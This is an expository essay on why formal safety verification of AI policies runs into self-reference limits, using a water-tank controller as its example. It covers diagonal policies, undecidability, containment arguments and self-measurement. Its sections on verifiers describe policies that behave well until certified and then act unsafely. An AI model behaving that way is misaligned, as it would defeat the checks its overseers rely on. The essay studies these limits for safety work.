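# Self-reference limits when a safety world model contains the policy being verified

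## How a safety proof comes to refer to the system it is about

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or machine meets its specification. Engineers verify aircraft controllers and processor designs this way. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for doing something similar with AI systems. In these proposals, someone describes the world mathematically, states in the same terms which outcomes are acceptable, and proves that the AI system's behaviour leads only to those outcomes. But the AI system, the computer that checks the proof and the people who read the result are all part of the world, so a complete description would include them. Proofs about a system that contains the prover, and forecasts about people who react to forecasts, run into limits that logicians and computer scientists have studied since the 1930s. How much these limits weaken a safety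 guarantee depends a good deal on how the self-reference arises.

### The parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" and the definitions. The scheme has three components besides the AI system. The world model is a mathematical description of how states of the world change, used to judge what actions lead to. The safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI system against the specification, relative to the world model, and issues a checkable proof or bound, called a certificate. The verifier tests the system's policy, which is the rule or program that maps what the system has observed to its next action.

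Definition B.1, in an appendix, turns this into mathematics. Let $A$ be a set of actions, $S$ a set of world states and $O$ a set of observations, and write $\Delta(X)$ for the probability distributions over a set $X$ and $\mathcal{P}(X)$ for its subsets. Then:

- a policy is a function $\pi : (O \times A)^* \times O \to \Delta(A)$, from the observations and actions so far to a distribution over next actions;
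- a world model is a function $m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$, from a state and an action to a set of distributions over the next observation and state;
- a specification $\psi$ gives each pair of a policy and a world model a value between 0 and 1;
- a verifier $V_\psi$ is an algorithm that takes a policy and a world model and computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$.

A guaranteed safe AI system is a tuple $\langle \pi, m, \psi, V_\psi \rangle$ for which $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ lies in some permissible set. The world model $m$ returns a set of distributions because modellers can sometimes assign probabilities to what happens next and sometimes can only list the possibilities (Knightian uncertainty).

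In these types, the policy is outside the model. The function $m$ takes an action as an input and is the same function whatever produced the action. The policy and the model are combined only when someone gives both to the verifier.

By contrast, Definition 3.1, the informal version in the body of the paper, requires the specification to encode society's criteria for risk and the verifier to supply a quantitative guarantee. It also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification, and to overestimate them conservatively where feasible. Some of those effects involve the AI system itself, which may wear out its own hardware, install a new version of its own program, or alter how people behave around it.

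A modeller can let $S$ include the computer that runs the policy. But then there are two accounts of what the system does next: the value of $\pi$ on the history so far, and whatever the computer's physical state will cause it to output. Definition B.1 doesn't require the two to agree. And $m$ must still return an output for every action in $A$, including actions that this computer in this state cannot produce. Dalrymple and colleagues allow an incomplete model, with a level of detail that depends on the specification and the context of use. So the conflict is a problem only when the relevant effects occur through the AI system's own hardware, its successors, or other people's knowledge of it, which is probably often the case in ambitious uses of the scheme.

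### A tank and its valve

A water tank makes the difference between the harmless and the troublesome cases easy to see. The tank has a capacity of 10 units. In each step between 0 and 2 units flow in, and the policy, having read the level, chooses an outflow between 0 and 3. With $x$ for the level, $d$ for the inflow and $u$ for the outflow, the next level is

$$x' = \max(0,\; x + d - u),$$

and the tank is safe while $x \le 10$. (A value above 10 stands for a spill.) In the terms of Definition B.1, $S$ is the set of levels, $A$ is the interval from 0 to 3, an observation is a reading of the level, and $m(x, u)$ contains every distribution over the levels that an inflow between 0 and 2 can lead to. Let $\psi(\pi, m)$ be the lowest probability, over all patterns of inflow that the model permits, that the level never passes 10.

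One simple policy keeps the valve shut at level 8 or below and opens it fully above 8. From a level of 8 or less, the next level is at most $8 + 2 - 0 = 10$. From a level above 8 but no higher than 10, the next level is at most $10 + 2 - 3 = 9$. A tank that starts at or below 10 therefore never rises above 10. The verifier returns 1, and those two sums are the certificate.

Proving that a dynamical system will stay inside a safe region under a given control policy is ordinary verification. Dalrymple and colleagues treat such guarantees as routine in controller design for robots, drones and other machines.

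Two kinds of model appear in the example. The equation by itself is an action-conditioned model: it takes the outflow as an input and leaves open how anyone chooses it. Substituting the valve rule for $u$ gives a closed-loop model, a world model joined with a particular policy, which predicts the outflow along with everything else:

$$x' = \begin{cases} x + d & \text{if } x \le 8,\\ x + d - 3 & \text{if } x > 8. \end{cases}$$

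Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, express the same distinction compactly. They write $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ for the probability that an environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_{1:t}$ when the agent takes the actions $a_{1:t}$, and $\nu^\pi$ for the distribution over whole histories that the environment and a policy $\pi$ induce together. It is easy to get $\nu^\pi$ from $\nu$ and $\pi$, but recovering $\nu$ from $\nu^\pi$ requires conditional probabilities, which are defined only for actions that have positive probability. For instance, the closed-loop tank model has no value for the level that follows a shut valve at level 9, because the rule never shuts the valve there.

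The closed-loop model contains the policy but is not circular, because the loop runs through time. The current level determines the current valve setting, which helps determine the level one step later. The verifier treats the rule as a finite piece of text and examines it from outside. The rule never calls the verifier, and water flows in at the same rate whether or not a certificate exists, so everything the proof depends on was fixed before the verifier started. Difficulty arises when something the proof is about depends on the proof, or when the system doing the modelling falls within the scope of its own model, so "the model contains the policy" is too imprecise a description of the problem.

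### Agents outside and inside their world

The tank controller is a simple case because the proof treats it as outside the world of the tank. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the general contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game through buttons and a screen. He can hold the entire game in his mind, and he never has to think about his own brain because it isn't part of the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is an embedded agent, meaning a physical part of the world she reasons about. According to the paper, embedded agents lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them.

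The standard theoretical model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. Wyeth and Hutter describe it as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Its actions respond to what it perceives, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

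Definition B.1 models the world as a function that takes the action as an input, just as Alexei's game is a function of his button presses. Demski and Garrabrant point out that Emmy has no such function available, because she will take one action, and which one she takes is just another fact about the environment that contains her. Dualism is still a legitimate modelling choice, and it works very well for a valve on a tank. Verifiers can often keep the policy outside the model on purpose and prove something about every action it might take.

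Where that choice does not fit, self-reference arises in one of four ways. First, the policy may call the world model or the verifier while it is choosing an action. Second, something in the world may predict the policy or read the certificate. Third, the state may include the policy's hardware and later versions of the policy. Fourth, the state may include the verifier. The tank example, with small changes, illustrates all four.

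### The policy calls the verifier

The valve rule above works without a verifier present, but a more ambitious controller would check its actions as it runs. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies such a design. An intelligent but not fully trusted component, the suggester, proposes an action together with a formal proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of a default action, which could be doing nothing. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, or the default if it is not. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda in which an agent learns a world model, verifies against it and revises its policy in a continuing loop. The verifier there is "no longer an external auditor", and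 its output constrains each update of the policy. Although this is more an agenda than a working system, it makes the verifier's output one of the causes of the policy's behaviour.

Suppose the valve program may depart from the simple rule, say to save water for a dry spell, whenever a verifier confirms that the departure is safe. Whether this is circular depends on the query. "Can the level pass 10 in the next step after an outflow of $u$?" is not circular, because the answer is no exactly when $u \ge x - 8$, and checking this inequality doesn't involve the program. "Will the level ever pass 10 after an outflow of $u$ now?" is circular, because later levels depend on later outflows, which depend on the verifier's later answers about the same program.

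A program can exploit the loop by shutting the valve for good if the verifier returns "safe" and following the old rule if it returns "unsafe". Either answer is then wrong. The diagonal argument extends this result to every verifier of a certain kind by constructing, for each one, a program that does the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

### The world predicts the policy or reads the certificate

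Dalrymple and colleagues briefly mention a mild case. If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. But human drivers may become more aggressive around such vehicles once they are used to them, and the assessment might then no longer hold. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) treats this as normal for robots among people, because human counteractions change with the robot's trajectory. Demski and Garrabrant include stronger cases, in which the environment contains copies of the agent or reliable predictions of what it will do.

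Suppose an operator upstream of the tank reads the certificate, concludes that the tank cannot overflow, and opens a second pipe. The inflow now reaches 4 units per step. At level 8 the rule keeps the valve shut, so the next level is 12. No other rule would prevent an overflow for long, because the level rises by 1 unit per step even with the valve fully open. The bound of 2 was true when the verifier used it, but publishing the result made it false. If the pipes physically cannot carry more than 2 units per step, the proof still holds however the operator reacts.

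Prediction can make a spill more likely even when every inflow stays within the bound. Replace the careful rule with a sloppy one that, at level 9, leaves the valve shut with probability one half and otherwise opens it fully. Let the inflow be 0 or 2 with equal probability. A spill in the next step requires a shut valve and an inflow of 2, so if the two are independent, its probability is one quarter. Now suppose the valve program draws its coin flips from a pseudo-random number generator, and a machine upstream runs a copy of the program and sends 2 units exactly when the valve will be shut. The inflow is still 2 half the time, so a record of the inflow alone would look normal, but the probability of a spill doubles to one half. The worst-case proof for the careful rule does not assume independence, so it still holds against this predictor.

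### The state contains the policy's hardware and its successors

Definition B.1 treats a policy as one function for all time, but people replace real programs, and those programs run on chips. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. They cite Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips in which repeatedly accessing one row of cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* adds slower processes, such as structural fatigue and thermal deformation, that can later undermine a control guarantee.

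A single flipped bit can make the tank unsafe. Suppose the controller stores its threshold of 8 in binary, as 1000, and heat from the valve motor flips the last digit. The threshold is now 9. At level 9 the valve stays shut, 2 units come in, and the level rises to 11. The policy as a mathematical function is still safe, but the chip no longer computes it. The verifier cannot describe the faulty behaviour as a different policy under Definition B.1, because a policy there depends only on past observations and actions, and neither includes the chip's temperature. A model that covers this failure needs a state $(x, p)$, where $p$ is the program currently in memory, and the proof has to deal with every $p$ that could arise.

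Deliberate replacement has the same form. Fallenstein and Soares start from a model by Orseau and Ring in which the environment is a distribution $\rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_{1:t})$: given the policies so far, it yields the probability of each possible next policy. An agent in this framework has no right to assume that its later versions will share its aims. They are part of the environment, and it has to establish how they behave. In Fallenstein and Soares's own simplified version an action $a$ settles both what the agent does to the outside world and which policy $\pi'$ it will run next, so that leaving the code alone is one more choice of successor. The expected utility of taking $a$ after the observation $o$ is

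$$EU(o,a) = P'(*)\, EU'_* + \sum_{o'} P'(o')\, EU'(o', \pi'(o')).$$

The sum runs over what the successor might observe and how it would then act. The asterisk term covers the case where the boundary between agent and environment breaks down altogether, so that "receive an observation, then execute an action" no longer describes what happens. The flipped bit appears in this formula as an unplanned $\pi'$ or, if the damage is bad enough, in the asterisk term.

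The Future of Life Institute notes that when an agent builds other agents, its total effects include those of all its descendants, so judging it safe means understanding every descendant it might have. For a tank controller that downloads an update once a month, this could be manageable if each update is another short rule that a verifier can check by the same two sums. It is much harder if the update is a program that acts on proofs. If that successor reasons in the same formal system as its predecessor, Löb's theorem blocks the argument that whatever the successor proves safe will be safe.

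### The state contains the verifier

A verifier is also a program running on a computer. Most work in formal methods handles this by openly trusting the verifier. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, proved that a software layer between an AI agent and the outside world emits only permitted effects, whichever action the AI selects. Their proof therefore does not require trust in the AI model. The remaining trusted base includes the boundary rules, the assumption that every external effect passes through the modelled interface, and the verifier and compiler of Dafny, the programming language they used for the proof. The guarantee does not cover faults in the operating system or the hardware, which Moon and Varshney leave to other safeguards.

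Stopping there is sensible, but it fits poorly with the field's larger hopes. The British research agency ARIA built its programme around a "gatekeeper", which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) describes as an AI whose job is to understand fully the real-world interactions and consequences of another AI agent. The gatekeeper decides what that agent may do, so its verdicts are among the causes of those consequences, and a full understanding of the consequences has to include the gatekeeper. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, and the programme now concentrates on tools for modelling and proof. The qualification remains in the new plan, where any theorem in the shared database is true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms".

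In the tank example, suppose the verifier runs on the same board as the valve program, and the valve stays shut while the verifier searches for a proof. If the level starts at 6, it may reach 8 after one step of searching, 10 after two and 12 after three. A proof that takes three steps to find can arrive after the spill it rules out, so the theorem now needs a term for how long the verifier takes. The heat that flipped a bit in the threshold could just as easily flip the bit that holds the verdict. Moving the verifier to a separate machine, with a deadline after which the valve opens by default, solves the timing problem, but the correctness of that machine is then another assumption that the theorem doesn't prove.

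## Why no checker is right about every policy

The valve program that makes any verdict it receives false shows that one verifier is wrong about one program. A theorem about all verifiers needs such a program for each verifier. The apparent obstacle is that the program must give the verifier its own complete text, but a text that contained a full copy of itself, plus instructions for using the copy, would be longer than itself.

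### How a program gets hold of its own text

A program can avoid the obstacle by computing its text instead of storing it. Programmers use the name "quine", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, for a program that prints its own source without reading any file. In Python two lines are enough:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template. The second fills the template's gap, marked `%r`, with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. The stored text therefore appears twice in the output, once in quotation marks and once as an instruction, and the output is identical to the two lines above.

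Kleene's recursion theorem generalises this from printing to any computation. Write $\varphi_p(x)$ for the result of running program $p$ on input $x$. For every computable function $g(p, x)$ of a program text and an input, there is a program $e$ with

$$\varphi_e(x) = g(e, x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

So if a program can compute $g(p, x)$ from any program text $p$ and input $x$, then some program $e$ computes $g(e, x)$ on every input $x$, with its own text as the first argument. To prove this, let $s$ be the mechanical procedure that takes a two-input program $p$ and returns the one-input program that runs $p$ with $p$'s own text as the first input, so that $\varphi_{s(p)}(x) = \varphi_p(p, x)$. Let $q$ be a program that computes $g(s(p), x)$ from $p$ and $x$, and set $e = s(q)$. Then $\varphi_e(x) = \varphi_q(q, x) = g(s(q), x) = g(e, x)$. In this proof, $q$ is the template, and $s$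 fills its gap with $q$'s own text.

On an actual computer, a running program could use a cruder method and copy the part of memory that holds its code (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*). Blocking access to that memory would not help, since the theorem shows that the program can reconstruct its code anyway.

### A policy that runs its own verifier

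Let $V$ be any verifier that takes the text of a policy and a world model and, if it stops, returns "safe" or "unsafe". (In Definition B.1 the verifier receives the policy as a function, but an algorithm can only read a function through some finite description, such as a program.) Let $m$ be the tank model, and let the careful rule be the original one, which opens the valve only above level 8. The diagonal policy $D$ is this program:

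1. Compute the text $d$ of this program.
2. Run $V(d, m)$, a fixed number of instructions in each time step.
3. While $V$ is still running, set the valve by the careful rule.
4. If $V$ has returned "safe", keep the valve shut from then on.
5. If $V$ has returned "unsafe", continue with the careful rule.

The recursion theorem supplies line 1. The other lines are ordinary programming, provided the policy has enough memory to run $V$. $D$ also satisfies Definition B.1, because the number of observations so far determines how far $V$ has run.

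If $V$ returns "safe", the level is at most 10 at that point, but with the valve shut and an inflow of 2 it passes 10 within six steps, so the certificate is false. If $V$ returns "unsafe", $D$ follows the careful rule forever and never spills, so that verdict is also false. If $V$ never stops, $D$ is safe but $V$ issues no certificate. The argument requires only that $V$ be an algorithm $D$ can run, so no verifier answers correctly about every policy.

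Replacing the verdict with a probability bound doesn't help. Let line 4 shut the valve whenever $V$'s bound lies in the permissible range. $V$ could then certify a probability of at least 0.99 that the tank never spills, for a policy whose worst-case value is 0. (Randomising the verdict is a different way out, which relies on fixed-point theorems.)

A verifier is sound if it never returns "safe" for an unsafe policy, and complete if it returns "safe" for every safe one. A verifier can still be sound if it sometimes withholds its certificate. A sound $V$ cannot return "safe" for $D$, so $D$ is safe and $V$ will never certify it. $D$ then sets the valve exactly as the careful rule does at every step. $V$ may well certify the careful rule on the basis of two sums, yet it can't certify $D$, which is a different text with the same behaviour.

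Anyone who already trusts $V$ can follow this argument and conclude that $D$ is safe, but $V$ can't prove this the same way, because the argument assumes that $V$ is sound, and a consistent prover cannot establish its own soundness. An engineer could add $D$ to a list of approved policies and get a verifier $V'$ that is still sound and slightly less incomplete, but $V'$ would have its own diagonal policy.

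How much this limit matters in practice depends on which policies people want to certify, and running a water tank doesn't require $D$. A controller that runs $V$ and then follows the careful rule whatever the verdict also contains the verifier, but it is easy to certify because the verdict doesn't affect its behaviour. The problem is line 4, where a favourable verdict leads to bad behaviour. Melo and colleagues describe a less conspicuous version, a model that behaves like an ordinary one on most inputs but, if certified, produces an unacceptable output on at least one. Ordinary testing could easily miss it.

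### Forbidding calls to the verifier does not help

Banning policies that run a verifier would not remove the limit, because it also applies to policies that contain no self-reference. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove this for the harming problem, which is to decide whether a given program will harm humans when run on a given input. They construct a program that first runs an arbitrary Turing machine $T$ on an input $I$ and then executes an explicit harmful routine. This program does harm if and only if $T$ halts on $I$. A correct test for harm would therefore decide the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936.

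The tank version is a policy that follows the careful rule, simulates one instruction of $T$ in each time step, and permanently shuts the valve if $T$ halts. It is safe exactly when $T$ never halts. Even with unlimited time, no sound verifier can certify every safe policy of this form. If one could, we could decide whether $T$ halts by running $T$ and the verifier side by side until $T$ stopped or the certificate appeared.

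Rice's theorem (1953) is the general result. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on what a program computes, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The diagonal policy's construction gives a proof. Given a supposed decider, a program $a$ with the property and a program $b$ without it, we can write a program that runs the decider on its own text, then imitates $b$ if the answer is yes and $a$ if it is no, so the decider is wrong about that program. Safety in the tank is such a property, since the careful rule has it and a permanently shut valve does not.

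The theorem covers only behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that properties of the description itself, such as having at most 100 states, are decidable. Verifiers can use this by checking a policy's form. For example, a checker that accepts only texts of the form "open the valve fully above level $k$, otherwise keep it shut", with $k$ between 0 and 8, always stops and never certifies an unsafe policy, but it rejects every safe policy written in any other way.

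### Wolpert's version for physical devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves a version of the limit that doesn't involve computation. The limit is therefore not just a result of assuming that computers have unlimited memory, as Turing machines do and physical computers don't.

Let $U$ be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow, whatever those laws are. An inference device is a pair of functions $(X, Y)$ on $U$. The setup function $X(u)$ gives the device's configuration in history $u$, including the question it must answer. The conclusion function $Y(u)$ gives its answer, 1 for yes or $-1$ for no, and each answer occurs in at least one history. Anything else one might want to know, such as tomorrow's level in the tank, is also a function $\Gamma$ on $U$ with at least two values.

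The device weakly infers $\Gamma$ if for every possible value $\gamma$ there is a setup $x$, occurring in at least one history, such that

$$Y(u) = 1 \iff \Gamma(u) = \gamma \qquad \text{for every } u \text{ with } X(u) = x.$$

For each question of the form "is the value $\gamma$?", some configuration of the device guarantees a correct answer.

No device weakly infers its own conclusion. If one did, we could set $\Gamma = Y$ and $\gamma = -1$, which makes the question "is your answer no?" Some setup $x$ would then guarantee that $Y(u) = 1$ exactly when $Y(u) = -1$, for every history $u$ with that setup. At least one such history exists, and $Y$ has a single value there, so the condition fails.

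Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of the first can occur together with every setup of the second in some history. Wolpert's first theorem is that two distinguishable devices cannot weakly infer each other. Suppose a monitor beside the tank has conclusion $Y_1$ and a valve program has conclusion $Y_2$. If each infers the other, the monitor has a setup that guarantees $Y_1 = Y_2$, and the valve program has a setup that guarantees $Y_2 = -Y_1$. If the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history $Y_1 = -Y_1$, which is impossible because $Y_1$ is either 1 or $-1$.

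These proofs don't assume chaos, quantum indeterminism, a limit on the speed of signals or any particular physical constants. They don't limit computing power either, so they would apply even to a machine that could solve the halting problem. The order of events doesn't matter either. Wolpert gives the example of a computer in a deterministic, classical universe. At noon, the computer must display "yes" or "no" to answer whether the universe at midnight will be outside a certain set of states. The set consists of the midnight states that follow, under the laws of physics, from all the noon states in which the display reads "yes". No program loaded into the computer beforehand can guarantee that the display will be correct at noon, even if the program contains the correct answer.

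The proofs assume that the device is part of the universe it answers questions about, and they use a demanding standard of success. A device that can only be set up to answer yes is always right about "is your answer yes?" but still fails the definition because it is wrong about "is your answer no?" So the theorem rules out infallibility but implies nothing about how often a device will be wrong. Every device has some yes-or-no function that it can't infer, but for every function there is some device that infers it, much as $V'$ can certify the policy that defeats $V$. Inference between independent devices can run in one direction, so a verifier may be able to predict a policy as long as the policy can't be set up to predict the verifier.

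### Whether undecidability makes superintelligence uncontainable

Alfonseca and colleagues use the harming problem to argue that containing a superintelligent machine is incomputable. They define such a machine as one whose program can simulate any Turing machine and takes the state of the world as its input. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. That strategy would have to solve the harming problem, which is incomputable.

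The argument depends heavily on the words "and allows it to act otherwise", because a strategy that blocks every action is trivial to compute and lets no harmful one through. The theorem excludes a filter that blocks all the harmful runs and none of the harmless ones. The claim has become more cautious since the preprint. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, called containment impossible in principle, but the published abstract says this only of "total containment". The published version also says that approximate solutions exist for other incomputable problems, and that the best case is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. This may still be too pessimistic, because it doesn't separate rejecting safe policies from certifying unsafe ones. A sound verifier makes only the first kind of error, so it can have a positive error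 rate without issuing any false certificates.

The ability to simulate any Turing machine doesn't by itself make a policy's safety undecidable. Suppose a valve program runs any computations at all while the level is 8 or below and sets the outflow from the results, keeping the valve shut if they aren't ready in time. Above 8, it opens the valve fully. The two sums that certify the careful rule also certify this program, whatever it computes. Moon and Varshney's boundary layer for AI agents has the same structure, since its proof holds whichever action the AI selects.

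Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of containment by comparing it with recognising a "busy beaver", a Turing machine that halts after writing the most symbols possible for its number of states. In 2016 they reported that nobody had managed to prove that about 40 machines with five working states run for ever. An online collaboration has since settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The undecidability of the general problem did not prevent this, and we can't use it to estimate how hard any particular case will be.

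### Deploying only policies from a checkable class

Alfonseca and colleagues consider restricting the class of programs but reject the idea. They argue that formal verification works for train scheduling, but that machines meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change need Turing-complete languages and the state of the world as input. No theorem supports this judgement about usefulness, but it may be right for open-ended work, where harm can occur many steps after any single action and there is no simple threshold to enforce.

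Melo and colleagues accept the undecidability result but argue that nobody has to deploy arbitrary programs. Developers can start with a finite set of models and operations that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which yields an unlimited number of policies with that property. The paper's main example is a feed-forward neural network, which always halts because it performs a fixed amount of computation. A judge function is a program that returns whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If the network's inputs are $L$ bits long, one can run it on all $2^L$ of them and pass each output to the judge. Whether every output is acceptable is therefore decidable, though the check is usually intractable. A design that needs less computation runs the judge on each output during operation and substitutes an approved default whenever the judge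 rejects one.

Halting on every input is not sufficient for a policy to be checkable, although Melo and colleagues sometimes write as if it were. Consider a program that takes a number $n$, runs a machine $T$ for $n$ steps, and outputs something forbidden if $T$ has stopped by then. It halts on every input, but whether it ever outputs anything forbidden depends on whether $T$ halts, which is undecidable in general. The exhaustive check in the neural-network example is possible because the input size is fixed. Halting isn't necessary either, since the careful rule runs for ever and has a two-line certificate.

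Agents bring the problem back because they run a model that always halts inside a loop. The tank policy that simulates one instruction of $T$ per time step finishes each step promptly, but its safety over the whole run is still undecidable in general. Melo and colleagues recognise this danger and propose a global step counter, or a built-in parameter with the same effect, that forces the system into a final state after a tractable number of steps. They suggest keeping the number of final states small, perhaps about 32, so that human specialists can examine each one. They note that this makes alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned.

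Gumbau Mezquita objects that the difficulty returns for finite systems when a guarantee must cover all of them. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. The proof describes a Turing machine's run as a finite table of times and tape cells, and constructs a sentence that is true in some finite structure if and only if the machine halts. Exhaustive search can check a property on one fixed finite structure, although this can be intractable in the worst case. No algorithm can decide, for every first-order property, whether it holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a system that rewrites itself needs a guarantee for all configurations because nobody knows which one comes next.

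He supports this with a theorem about updates. Let $\Phi$ be a computable rule that turns each program into its successor. Under certain conditions on $\Phi$, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update will leave its safety status unchanged. He infers that certification can persist only for a system that has stopped changing its behaviour. This doesn't follow, because a particular program can have a certificate even if no algorithm works for every program. For example, suppose a valve program switches its threshold between 7 and 8 every month. Its behaviour never stops changing, but both versions keep the tank at or below 10, and a single short proof covers the whole sequence. The proof holds even if the same update rule would make some other safe program unsafe, which is essentially what his theorem assumes. His result is still a reason not to wait to see what a system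 turns into and then rely on a general-purpose checker to judge it.

### Checking one's own reading of the rules

A self-verification problem can be decidable and still take a lot of computation to solve. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026) models an AI system that has to check whether it has interpreted its rules coherently. A statement contains $n$ ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, and a list of constraints on which meanings can go together. The statement is true exactly when at least one choice of meanings satisfies all of the constraints, and the problem is to decide whether it is true.

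In Young's example, the rules are to be helpful, be honest and protect privacy. "Helpful" can mean providing what users request or serving their best interests, and "privacy" can mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. Providing what users request requires a record of the conversation, so that meaning of "helpful" conflicts with reading "privacy" as not recording conversations. With a third term that has two meanings, there are eight combinations to test, and with $n$ such terms there are $2^n$.

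Young proves that the problem is NP-complete. The proof translates 3-SAT, the problem of finding truth values that satisfy a list of three-part clauses, by turning each variable into an ambiguous term and each clause into a constraint. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. But the definition is self-referential only in that the statement is about its own terms. Its truth doesn't depend on anyone's verdict about it, so no diagonal argument arises and exhaustive search always gives the correct answer.

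Young goes further and suggests that an AI system which responds quickly to a complex question of interpretation cannot have verified its reading completely. This doesn't follow from a worst-case result, since three terms take only eight checks and many larger cases are easy too. The same proof also shows that although finding a consistent interpretation may be hard, checking a proposed one takes time roughly proportional to the number of terms and constraints. In a certificate scheme, an AI system could therefore find an interpretation and submit it, and a small independent program could confirm that it satisfies every constraint.

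## Why a system cannot simulate itself in full

The recursion theorem lets a program compute its own text, but three limits can prevent a controller from predicting its own behaviour by running that text. These are the memory a copy takes up, the time a simulation takes, and the information one part of a system can obtain about the whole. They rest on different assumptions, and a system can sometimes escape one while the others still hold.

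### Memory

A machine with $n$ bits of memory has $2^n$ possible states. Suppose it sets aside $k$ of those bits, with $k < n$, for an exact and continually updated copy of its whole state. These bits have only $2^k$ settings, so at least two states of the machine share a setting, and the copy can't distinguish between them. Compression doesn't help, because no code can shorten every state. If $k = n$, the machine has no bits left for anything else. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, the agent's self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent.

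A quine reproduces only its own code, which doesn't change while the program runs, so it isn't a counterexample. Say the valve controller has 4 kilobytes of code and 12 kilobytes of working memory. It can copy its code into the working memory, but it can't also fit a copy of all 12 kilobytes of current contents there, since those contents now include the copied code. To predict the next valve setting by simulation, the controller would need both the code and the current state.

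The counting argument assumes that all $2^n$ states can occur. If a machine stores every bit twice, only $2^{n/2}$ states occur in normal use, and either half correctly describes the whole machine. But if heat flips a bit in one half, as in the controller whose threshold changed from 8 to 9, the other half still describes a machine without the fault. A self-description that relies on redundancy can therefore be accurate in normal operation and wrong about hardware faults, which are among the most important things for a safety model to cover.

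### Time

Extra memory doesn't remove the time limit. Suppose the valve program, before it sets the valve, simulates itself step by step up to the moment when it sets the valve, and then needs $c$ further steps to use the result. If the whole process takes $T$ steps, so does the process it simulates, because that is the same program with the same input. Even a simulator that runs as fast as the original would need

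$$T = T + c,$$

which no finite $T$ satisfies when $c$ is positive. The program starts a simulation, inside which it starts a simulation, and so on, and it never sets the valve.

This equation covers only step-by-step simulation, and a program might have a quicker way to predict itself. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) adapts the halting-problem proof to show that decision-making systems cannot in general predict what they will decide, whether or not their decision process is deterministic. Real decisions usually have a deadline, and for that case *Free agency and determinism* (2021) discusses Lloyd's conclusion that predicting a decision in general takes a process at least as involved as making it.

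A diagonal argument that counts running time shows that no predictor can be right about every program that runs for at most $t$ steps if the predictor always finishes early enough for such a program to run it and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Particular programs can still have shortcuts. For example, anyone can predict what the careful valve rule will do from the level alone.

### Measurement from inside

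*The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proves that an observer measuring a system it is part of cannot distinguish all of that system's present states. The theorem holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or randomly.

Let $\Gamma$ be a state of the whole system, and let its restriction $R(\Gamma)$ be the corresponding state of the observer. According to the version of the theorem in *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012), the observer can't tell $\Gamma$ from $\Gamma'$ if $R(\Gamma) = R(\Gamma')$. The argument assumes that the observer's own state determines its conclusions, and that some different states of the whole leave the observer in the same state. The observer must therefore reach the same conclusion in both states of such a pair. *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements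 and State Collapse* (2010) attributes the ambiguity to the observer having to describe its own state as well as the state of everything else.

For instance, a monitor on the tank may read "level 8" whether or not the tank wall has a hairline crack. A crack sensor would separate those two cases, but the sensor and its wiring would add new states that the monitor must also distinguish. Unlike the counting argument, this one applies even to a monitor with infinite memory. Such a memory has room for a copy of itself, but its present contents don't determine the present state of the whole system if anything outside the memory can vary while those contents stay the same.

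An outside observer may be able to distinguish states that an inside observer cannot. *Relational Quantum Measurements, Information and State Collapse* describes a quantum superposition and a random mixture that leave the inside observer in the same restricted state. A second observer can measure a quantity on the whole system that averages to zero for the mixture but generally not for the superposition.

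The theorem rules out distinguishing all states, but many useful measurements don't require that. The tank certificate requires only that the level starts at or below 10, which a gauge can establish. If a certificate required the exact present state of a system containing the verifier, the verifier could never fully check that premise.

### Self-simulation that finishes late

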